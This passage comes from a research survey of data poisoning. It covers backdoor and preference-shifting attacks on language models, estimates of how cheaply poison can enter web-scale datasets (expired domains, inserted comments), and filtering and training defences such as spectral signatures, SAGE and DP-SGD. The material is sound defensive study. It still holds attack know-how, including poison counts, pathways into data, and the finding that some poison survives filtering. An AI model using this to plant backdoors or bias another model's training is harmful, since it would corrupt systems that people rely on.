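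Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs on the same mix of data had almost identical training losses, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The clean data still mattered because it kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor performed the hidden action on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when most examples were poisoned. An attacker who uses too much poisoned data therefore makes the backdoor easier to notice.

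Researchers have also planted backdoors in larger models, but with more poisoned data. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned about 800 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the backdoors generally had high success rates. In most of these models, 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and the lowest fraction was 1%.

### Loss of general quality

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with clean examples of the same kinds of text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage in models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison resembled that in the backdoor experiments, with a trigger followed by random text or by a French translation. But they tested the models on clean text without the trigger, and compared each poisoned model with a clean one trained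 in the same way. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poison fraction ε:

Δ ≈ Cε^a

The exponent a was generally not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. So for a given model and training schedule, diluting the same poison with more clean text reduces the damage. The same poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a model whether its training dataset is small or large, but noticeably lower its general quality only if the dataset is small.

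A smooth model of training predicts a quadratic law, with a = 2. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, with a loss of θ²/2 on clean data and (θ − 1)²/2 on poisoned data. The clean optimum is θ = 0. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2

The minimum is at θ = ε, so the parameter moves in proportion to the poison fraction. Influence functions predict this kind of shift. But the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the shift raises it by only ε²/2. With 1% poison the increase is 0.00005, and with 2% it is four times as large. Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds with many parameters if the losses are smooth and the clean optimum is a minimum with no flat directions. If training stops before the optimum, the clean loss still has a slope there, which adds a term proportional to ε, also a whole-number power.

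They therefore looked for something that is not smooth, and propose a combination of heavy-tailed data and a cut-off. In heavy-tailed data, rare and extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Suppose a learner limits the effect of each example to a maximum τ. A higher limit preserves more information from rare clean examples but lets each poisoned example do more harm. If the error from lost information shrinks as τ^(−β) and the error from poison grows as ετ^γ, the two are equal at

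τ = ε^(−1/(β + γ))

Both errors are then proportional to ε^(β/(β + γ)). The loss near a minimum grows with the square of the error, which gives

a = 2β/(β + γ)

For example, if β = 2 and γ = 1, then a is 4/3. Cutting the poison fraction by a factor of 100 would then cut the damage by a factor of about 460, compared with 10,000 under the quadratic law. Small amounts of poison are therefore more harmful than the smooth model implies.

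Standard training does not limit the effect of each example in this way, but Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training has a similar effect. Training quickly learns the combinations of weights that strongly affect the loss and takes much longer to learn those that affect it weakly. When training stops, the weak ones are still partly unlearned, which loses some clean information but also keeps out some of the poison. This explanation of the measured power law is still a hypothesis. In a model with 168 million parameters, Halder and colleagues found signs of the heavy-tailed distribution of strong and weak combinations that it requires, but they also had to assume that their training runs happened to end near the point where the error from lost clean information balances the error from poison.

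The simplified model also implies that rare features are more vulnerable to poisoning. When every feature has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the poison everywhere. When a feature has only a few, one poisoned example can ruin it, and ε determines how many features are ruined this way. In one version of the model, the damage is proportional to ε when clean examples are plentiful and to √ε, which is much larger for small ε, when they are scarce. The hospital data with very few children showed a similar weakness.

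### Shifting a model's preferences

An attacker may also want a model to favour one company or claim over another. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested this with the kind of text people could post in public comments. They chose three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as safety or cost. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

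The researchers trained models of five sizes from scratch on web text, using about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then applied instruction tuning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from example requests and responses, without any poison. For each test question, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company or to the same answer with the two names swapped. The table shows how often it preferred the attacker's company, averaged over the three pairs:

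| Parameters | Before tuning: clean | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: clean | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 68.4% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 63.2% | 69.8% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 55.0% | 56.2% | 54.4% |
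| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Before instruction tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the training data shifted preferences by about 19 to 21 points at every model size. Tuning removed most of this shift, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and 4% and 14% in the two largest. Poison without question-and-answer labels, which is harder to filter out, worked about as well before tuning but left no measurable effect in the largest model afterwards.

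The experiment kept the poisoned fraction fixed, so the larger models trained on more poisoned tokens in total. The results before tuning still allow a rough comparison of count and fraction. The model with 65 million parameters trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, a fraction of 0.01%, and its preferences shifted by 9.5 points. The model with 709 million parameters trained on about 280,000, a fraction of 0.001%, and its preferences shifted by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison in each model, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. In both comparisons, similar amounts of poison had similar effects although the fractions differed tenfold. Another pair of models fits this pattern less well, since about 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points and 520,000 shifted the largest by 11.2.

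In one of these studies, post-training removed most of the preference for a company, and removed more of it in larger models. In another, it left the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues almost intact. This may be because ordinary post-training examples never contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to stop responding to it. The studies also used different amounts and kinds of post-training, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of attack under the same conditions.

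### Easy and hard targets

Published success rates for attacks on image classifiers can also exaggerate the danger. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues tested well-known attacks under the same conditions and found them very sensitive to the experimental set-up. Several attacks that had looked strong in their original papers were much weaker when the training was more realistic. Attackers who do not know the victim's network must design their poison on a substitute, which greatly reduces their success rate.

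Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, question the use of average success rates. They applied gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, to 100 aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10. For each photograph, they tried to make a network misclassify it as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the training images and ran training eight times per attack. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every run, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

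The researchers could predict much of this difference without carrying out an attack. They trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly throughout training. Images that the networks consistently classified correctly were harder to attack. For some wrong answers, the attack success rate was 47.3% on these images, compared with 93.8% on images that the clean networks classified less reliably. Shafahi and colleagues similarly found that aeroplanes classified with low confidence were easier targets.

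A second measure depends on which wrong answer the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues started with a clean network, calculated the gradient that would make that answer more probable, and found the smallest single step along it that changed the network's prediction. A longer step suggests that the network is further from making that mistake, and that an attacker would need more influence over its weights.

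The average therefore overstates the risk to well-recognised images and understates the risk to unusual ones. An attacker who can choose among many targets will do better than the average, while one who needs to change the answer for a particular image may do much worse. Even the difficult targets were far from safe, although these attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean training data and the network's design.

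### Getting poison into training data

Poisoning a large public dataset can be cheap. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could have replaced part of LAION-400M by buying expired domains. Poisoning 0.01% of the dataset this way would have cost about $60, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). That share contains far more images than Carlini and Terzis needed for their attacks on CLIP models.

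For text, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set for language models. They therefore studied comment sections, which exist all over the web, and estimated how likely a comment is to reach the final training data. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of web pages, without posting anything on real websites, and ran the copies through the software that prepares Dolma 3.

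Comments appeared on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they examined. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Filters for text quality and language then removed most of the remaining pages, leaving 5.5%. Multiplying these gives the share of all pages on which an inserted comment would end up in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this possible with automated posting. But many sites may block such posts, and developers who use other filters could keep a different share of the poisoned pages.

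The figure of 250 documents also does not apply directly to comments. It comes from the gibberish backdoor, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish backdoor but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. Such propaganda had a smaller effect on models, however, and that effect mostly disappeared after instruction tuning.

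At least one group is openly trying to poison AI models. In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to link to pages of corrupted data so that AI companies' crawlers will collect them. Much of the data is computer code with subtle errors. The anonymous organisers hope to damage the models that train on it. The appeal and the corrupted pages are documented, but the report gave no evidence that any model had become worse. Because the faulty code has no trigger, the campaign resembles an attempt to lower general quality more than a backdoor attack. A few hundred documents would probably not be enough to do that, since models also train on large amounts of working code.

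## Searching learned features for poisoned examples

A poisoned network's features are often very useful for finding poison, even though the network learned them from the poisoned data (premise 5). A trigger predicts the attacker's label well, so training tends to produce features that respond strongly to it, and poisoned examples end up close together in the learned representation. A developer can train a network on suspect data, look for such groups in its features, delete the examples in them and train again. Many of these filters use a network that has already learned from the poison, whereas Clemente and colleagues found signs of conflicting facts in a model that had not yet learned them.

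### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced an early filter of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the learned representation h of each.
3. Calculate the average h̄ of these vectors and subtract it from each of them.
4. Find the direction v in which the resulting vectors vary most, known as the top singular direction.
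5. Give each example the score ((h − h̄)·v)², the square of its distance from the average along v.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the developer expects.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The method depends on the poison changing the direction of greatest variation. Suppose a share ε of the examples with one label is poisoned, and the centres of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance d apart. If both groups have variance σ² in every direction, the variance along the line between the centres is

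σ² + ε(1 − ε)d²

At right angles to that line it is only σ², so v points from one group to the other. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups if neither has a variance above σ² in any direction and

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

There is then a cut-off with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it.

In a two-dimensional example, 1,000 images are labelled "bird". The 900 clean ones are centred on (0, 0) and the 100 poisoned ones on (8, 0), and both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction. The average of all the images is (0.8, 0). The variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 64 = 6.76 horizontally and 1 vertically, so v is horizontal. An image at the centre of the clean group scores (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64, and one at the centre of the poisoned group scores (8 − 0.8)² = 51.84. Removing the 150 images with the highest scores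 deletes practically all the poisoned images and about 50 clean ones. The condition holds because d² is 64 and 6σ²/ε is 60.

If both groups instead have a vertical variance of 16, perhaps because some birds are flying and others are sitting, the direction of greatest variation is vertical. The groups do not differ in that direction, so the scores no longer separate them. Natural variation of this kind is a problem in raw pixels, where Tran and colleagues found the trigger's signal too weak to detect. The trigger stands out much more in the learned representation. Adding backdoored cars to the "cat" class raised the largest singular value, a measure of the variation along v, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

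The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with eight pairs of classes. For each pair, they added backdoored images of one class to the 5,000 clean images of the other, using 250 images (5%) in one test and 500 (10%) in another. In nine of the 16 tests, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst case it missed 57 out of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. After retraining, the rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. The filter also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class with more natural variation.

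These conditions were favourable because all the poisoned images in a test had the same trigger, came from one class and had a false label. The developer also needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and has to delete examples from every class if they don't know which one the attacker chose. With a limit of 500, the procedure removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total, at most 500 of which are poisoned.

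### Clusters, neighbours and gradients

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of evidence differently in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They assumed that a network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. For example, it would label a clean image "speed limit" because it has the features of a speed limit sign, but a poisoned image "speed limit" because it has the features of a stop sign together with a trigger. For each class, their method reduces the activations of the last hidden layer to ten numbers per example and divides the examples into two clusters.

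This always produces two clusters, even for a clean class, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. A cluster much smaller than the other is suspicious, since clean classes in these tests split no more unevenly than 70 to 30. A more reliable check is to train a new network without the cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. It mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, while it gives poisoned ones the label of the class they came from.

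When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits, clustering the learned features correctly sorted 99.97% of the examples as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Clustering the features made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. One of the poisoned reviews it detected called a film the best independent film of the year so far, but was labelled "negative" and ended with the attacker's signature. Poisoned examples made up at least 10% of their class in all of these tests.

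Clean-label poison needs another approach because it may have no common trigger. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter based on each image's neighbours in feature space. A poisoned frog image that collides with an aeroplane there has mostly aeroplanes around it. The filter removes an image if its label is not the most common one among its k nearest training examples. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, they cannot form a majority of the neighbours.

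The filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision images and only 0.6% of the clean ones. Against a related attack, it removed all 510 poisoned images and 4.3% of the clean ones. It worked less well when the target class was much smaller than the others, because there were too few correctly labelled neighbours to outvote the poisoned images. Peri and colleagues solved this by duplicating images in the small class until the classes were equal in size. The features came from networks they had first trained on clean data, so these results do not show what a developer could find with features learned from poisoned data.

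In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked at gradients during training instead. They started from the observation that only about 8% of the poisoned images in a gradient-matching attack accounted for its success when the victim trained a network from scratch. These effective images start from different clean pictures, and their gradients move towards the target's gradient along different paths. They therefore become isolated, with gradients unlike those of the rest of their class or of one another.

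Their method, EPIC, first trains the network normally for a while. Then, every few passes through the data, it selects representative images from each class so that, as far as possible, every image has a gradient close to that of some representative. If no other image is assigned to a representative, EPIC treats that representative as isolated and drops it. Dropping the images with the highest loss instead was much less effective and removed more clean images, which fits the earlier argument against rejecting surprising examples.

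Yang and colleagues compared the filters on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned by gradient matching:

| Filter | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% |
| EPIC, 10% of images as representatives | 2.3% | 92.50% |
| EPIC, 20% | 1.0% | 89.71% |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% |

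All of the filters helped, but lowering the attack success rate from 2.3% to 0.7% reduced accuracy by more than five points. EPIC was less effective against a backdoor with a hidden trigger, reducing its success rate from 78.5% to 11.6%.

### Starting from a few verified examples

These filters have to decide what counts as suspicious without knowing whether any particular example is poisoned. *SAGE* instead starts with 22 examples that an expert has checked, which for CIFAR-10 are two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones. It also avoids the problem in premise 5 by training its feature extractor on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. For every other training image, it estimates the probability of poison as a weighted average over the verified examples:

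ĝ = Σ exp(τs)g / Σ exp(τs)

Here g is 1 for a poisoned verified example and 0 for a clean one, s is the similarity between the example's features and the image's, and τ determines how much the closest examples count. *SAGE* removes the image if ĝ is at least 0.5. With 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones, the poisoned examples need on average ten times the weight of the clean ones for ĝ to reach 0.5.

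The researchers compared this with older filters, including Meta-Sift (2023), which ranks examples by how likely they are to be clean. These are the results for gradient matching with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, averaged over 20 runs:

| Filter | Poisoned images found | Images removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| *SAGE* | 480 | 897 | 5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 39 | 225 | 10% |
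| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |

*SAGE* found nearly all the poison and discarded less than 2% of the data, while EPIC discarded about 40% for the same attack success rate. The attack's low success rate against the nearest-neighbour filter is odd, since the filter found only 39 of the 500 poisoned images. It may have caught some of the few effective ones. But the networks trained after this filtering also lost almost five points of accuracy, although the filter had removed less than 0.5% of the data, so some other difference in training may have weakened the attack in the defended runs.

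The same filter also did much worse on feature collision than in the original tests, finding an average of only 34 of 500 poisoned images in one setting. Results from one experimental set-up evidently do not carry over to another, even for the same type of attack.

For backdoors, the comparison included two further filters. SPECTRE (2021) improves on spectral signatures by estimating the natural variation of each class in a way that resists outliers. FLARE (2025) combines activations from all the hidden layers. The researchers used four clean-label attacks, with 1% of the training set poisoned, and measured these attack success rates:

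| Attack | No filter | *SAGE* | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

FLARE had the best success rates, but its networks were only 46% to 55% accurate on clean images, compared with 93% to 95% for *SAGE*. Activation clustering worked well against one attack and had almost no effect on the other three. *SAGE* was the only filter that helped against all four attacks while keeping the network accurate, although up to 46% of triggered images still produced the attacker's answer.

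Finding the two verified poisoned images may be the hard part. *SAGE* cites an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with altered features and correct labels. The filter removed about 200 clean images when the researchers took two clean examples from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose the clean examples at random. They did not test the filter with a poisoned image among those verified as clean. Some older filters that rely on a set of clean examples fail when less than 1% of that set is poisoned.

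*SCR* (November 2026) also uses a small set of clean examples. It approximates the features of each suspect example with the best mixture of clean examples from the same class, then subtracts that approximation. The remainder is the part that ordinary variation within the class cannot explain, and *SCR* checks whether many examples deviate in the same direction. In the two-dimensional example, the subtraction would remove much of the vertical variation that hid the poison.

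Filters can also reduce the harm from their mistakes by not treating every suspicious example as poison. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) deals with networks that learn tasks one after another. Its method sets aside examples whose features fit their class poorly, then examines them again to recover those that are still useful.

### Triggers and natural features

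Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to all such filters in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to another picture then biased the trained network towards "cat". But the same kind of dataset could arise innocently, for example if people like to photograph their cats in hats. A filter that uses only the data has to treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong in one of them.

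Some backdoors exist without an attacker changing the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet network classify it as a tennis ball, and other researchers had found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 networks. Anyone who notices such a feature can use it as a trigger. Deleting the images from which the network learned the feature would also remove much of what it learned about tennis balls and deer.

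Every successful filter must therefore rely on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify those behind existing ones. Spectral signatures and activation clustering require poisoned and clean examples to be separate in the learned representation. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not help a network classify clean ones, which is false for some clean-label attacks. Certified defences assume that common features are enough for good accuracy, although many useful features occur in only a few examples.

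Khaddaj and colleagues add an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as anything that is either present in an input or absent from it. Let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k other training examples have it. The output could be the probability of the example's label, for instance. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

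s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A working backdoor has to be strong in this sense. If 500 poisoned images raise the probability of the attacker's answer from 10% to 90%, each adds 0.16 percentage points on average. Images that share a feature like "sky" or "grass" each add much less. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger first.

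To find the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula that predicts the output for an example z from the training examples that were included:

output for z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over all included training examples i

The weight w(z, i) estimates how much including example i raises the output for z. Poisoned images teach the network the same association, so they raise one another's outputs. For any group of examples, the strength of the feature they share is approximately

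average weight between members of the group − average weight of other examples on members

The filter searches for groups with the highest value. An exact search would take too long, so the filter starts from many random groups and improves them by swapping members. It then removes the 10% of examples that appear most often in the best groups. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the exact version finds precisely the poisoned examples if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature of the same size and the fitted formula is accurate enough.

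In four tests with dirty labels, undefended networks correctly classified only 11% to 50% of triggered images. Activation clustering made almost no difference, and with spectral signatures the figure was still 31% or below in three of the tests. The new filter raised it to between 83% and 85% in all four, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about two to three points. It did equally well in four tests with clean labels. An earlier method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help a network classify clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight tests but much worse in one.

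Spectral signatures may have done so much worse here than in the original experiments because there was more poison, and such a large group of poisoned images is hard to treat as outliers. In two of the four dirty-label tests, poison made up 5% of the dataset, or 2,500 images, half as many as a clean CIFAR-10 class contains.

The new assumption also failed in one of these tests. With half of the poisoned images, the backdoor already worked so well that adding more made no difference, so its measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved this, but a developer who does not know how much poison there is would have to try several fractions. Training tens of thousands of networks is also impractical for anything much larger than these.

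Filtering is still useful despite this objection. A filter can find a group of examples with an unusually strong effect, but someone still has to decide whether the effect is wanted. That may be easy when every picture in the group has a yellow square in the corner, but difficult when the shared feature is a hat.

### Stealth and strength

A filter can stop an attack without finding every poisoned example. In a test on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images, *SAGE* found only about half of the poison, but the attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%. The poison a filter misses may also be less harmful than the poison it catches. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) studied clean-label attacks on classifiers built on a pretrained feature extractor. They reasoned that an attack can only work if its images resemble the target class inside the network. Their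 filter summarises an image's activations at many layers and removes the image if the summary is closest to another class's average.

Most of the poisoned images it missed did not poison a network even when the researchers trained one on them. De Gaspari and colleagues argue that filters based on the last layer alone are weaker, because gradient matching does not have to move an image far in that layer and because poisoned images no longer look unusual when there are many of them. Their own filter needs a feature extractor trained to resist small changes to its inputs.

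In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found a similar trade-off for backdoors. Using more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove from the trained network but easier to detect. An attacker needs to avoid both detection and repair, but researchers usually test attacks against only one of them at a time, which makes the attacks look more dangerous than they are.

Their repair method trains the network further on a small set of trusted images, to make the learned representation as different as possible from the original while keeping the answers on those images correct. This stopped all six attacks they tested and lowered accuracy by at most two points. It needed 500 trusted images for CIFAR-10 (1% of the training set) and about 32,000 for ImageNet (2.5%). The six attacks came from earlier papers, so they weren't designed to withstand this repair. On larger models and datasets,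 backdoors were easier to detect but harder to remove.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents that escape the filter may matter most. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor and 100 were not. A filter that catches 60% of the poison would therefore stop an attacker who plants 250 documents, because only 100 would remain, but not one who plants 1,000, because 400 would remain. Filtering forces the attacker to plant more documents, and how many more depends on the share the filter catches.

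### Poison that survives filtering

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the filter. Lukas and Kerschbaum note that stronger attacks have since defeated methods for cleaning training data, and Khaddaj and colleagues report the same for filters that look for separate groups in the learned representation. *SAGE* does not test its filter against attackers who know about it and leaves this to future work.

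Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, February 2026) found that poison in fine-tuning data for language models can survive each of the eleven data-level defences they tested, including spectral signatures, activation clustering and filters given details of the attack. Some defences reduced the attack's effect, but none stopped it consistently. The filters that review text did catch several older attacks, so their failure here was not simply due to poor design.

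In most tests every example in the fine-tuning set was poisoned, which favoured the attacker because methods that look for an unusual minority had no clean majority for comparison. In smaller experiments that mixed in clean data, success depended more on the poisoned share than on the number of poisoned examples, unlike in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues. Diluting the data may therefore give some protection. Even so, this poison was both hard to find and effective, so the trade-off between stealth and strength does not hold for every attack.

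Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers also examine the model's internal activations and audit its behaviour after training. When they audited models by asking directly about their preferences, another model flagged a problem in every test of ordinary poisoned models, but also in 30% of the tests of a clean one. Direct questions worked much less well on models with a backdoor. They also tried an automated auditing tool, which found little difference between poisoned and clean models.

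## Training methods that limit the influence of each example

A filter protects a model only if it finds enough of the poisoned examples. Some training methods instead leave them in the data and limit how much they can change the model. A few are certified defences, which come with a proof that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are poisoned.

### Clipped and noisy gradients

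An ordinary training step averages the gradients of a batch, so an example with an unusually long gradient has an unusually large effect. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the gradients of clean and poisoned pictures of clothing in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020). The poisoned pictures' gradients were longer and pointed in different directions. The difference in length was greater when the network had already learned the clean data, because the clean gradients had shrunk by then.

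They proposed "gradient shaping", which means limiting the length of gradients and reducing differences in their direction. To test the idea they used DP-SGD, a training method that other researchers had developed to protect privacy. For each batch of B examples, it shortens every gradient longer than C to length C, adds random noise to the sum, and then takes the usual step:

θ ← θ − (η/B)(Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

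Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1, a typical clean gradient has length 0.5, and a poisoned one has length 20. Without clipping, the poisoned example has as much influence on the update as 40 clean ones. Clipping reduces that to two. But because clipping limits each example separately, ten poisoned examples whose gradients point in the same direction still have as much influence as 20 clean ones.

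Differential privacy, the guarantee behind DP-SGD, has the same weakness. In its strictest form, it requires that changing one training example multiply the probability of any outcome of training by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stricter privacy. Changing M examples can then multiply it by e^(Mε). Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this to prove a limit on poisoning. Applied to an attack's chance of success, it is

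P(success with M poisoned examples) ≤ e^(Mε) × P(success with clean data)

If ε is 0.1 and the model would make the attacker's intended mistake 1% of the time without poisoning, ten poisoned examples can raise that to at most 2.7%, and 20 to at most 7.4%. With 47, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. DP-SGD usually provides a weaker version of differential privacy, in which the limit can fail with a small probability δ. In experiments on simpler private learners, Ma and colleagues found that attacks with enough poisoned examples succeeded, but did less damage than the theory allows.

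Hong and colleagues found that DP-SGD gave some protection even with so little noise that the privacy guarantee was meaningless. It halved the loss of accuracy from randomly flipped labels and stopped targeted attacks that used a single poisoned example. Attacks that used several poisoned examples needed more of them to succeed. DP-SGD did little against one strong attack on overall accuracy, but the researchers consider that attack unrealistic.

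DP-SGD performed worse in later tests. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested it against an improved version of feature collision on CIFAR-10. Every attack still succeeded when they added little noise. With ten times as much, 85% succeeded, and accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 70%. Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because clipping and noise also limit what a network can learn from a rare but correct example. Against a backdoor with a small Firefox logo as its trigger, the attack success rate rose from 80% to 94%.

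### Training against simulated poison

Geiping and colleagues proposed a defence that exposes the network to poison during training, with the correct labels. It works as follows for each batch:

1. Divide the images at random into a poison group, with about three quarters of them, and a target group.
2. Choose a false label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison group.
3. Alter the poison group slightly, using five steps of gradient matching, so that training on it would push the network towards the false label on the targets.
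4. Train the network on both groups with their original labels.

The network thus learns to classify the targets correctly despite the altered images. The developer needs neither verified clean data nor knowledge of the attacker's target, but must choose how large an alteration to prepare for.

The researchers tested this against attackers who knew about the defence and, where possible, designed their poison on a network trained with it. Each attack success rate comes from 20 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little:

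| Attack | Layers trained on the poisoned data | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison, which simulates the victim's training | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Improved feature collision | All, in a pretrained network | 80% | 0% |
| Improved feature collision | Final layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Original feature collision | Final layer only | 100% | 15% |
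| Backdoor with a hidden trigger | Final layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% |

In the defended network's feature space, the poisoned images no longer clustered around the target. The network assigned the target's correct class to those that did lie close to it, even though their training labels gave a different class. In effect, it treated these images as mislabelled. A large network can fit almost any label (premise 2), but this training made it less likely to fit labels that conflicted with the features.

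The protection has a price in accuracy and time. These are the results for several defences against the improved feature collision attack, with 1% of the data poisoned and only the final layer retrained:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |
| DP-SGD, high noise | 85% | 69.8% | 8 minutes |
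| Simulated poison, half of each batch | 70% | 89.8% | 35 minutes |
| Simulated poison, three quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |

The spectral filter did best here, but the conditions favoured it because the poison formed an obvious group and the researchers gave the filter the exact number of poisoned images. When networks trained from scratch on images poisoned by gradient matching, simulated poison protected them much better than the filters did. It still helped when the attacker poisoned 10% of the dataset, though less than with smaller amounts.

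For visible triggers, the simulated attack has to resemble the real one. The researchers put a small trigger patch on 5% of the training images and tested several kinds of simulated patch as a defense. Random-noise patches reduced the success rate of a noisy checkerboard trigger from 70% to 30%, but reduced the Firefox logo's only from 80% to 66%. Patches cut from other training images reduced both rates to about 26%, with almost no loss of accuracy. An attacker could still look for a trigger that resembles neither kind of patch.

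### Adversarial training against altered images

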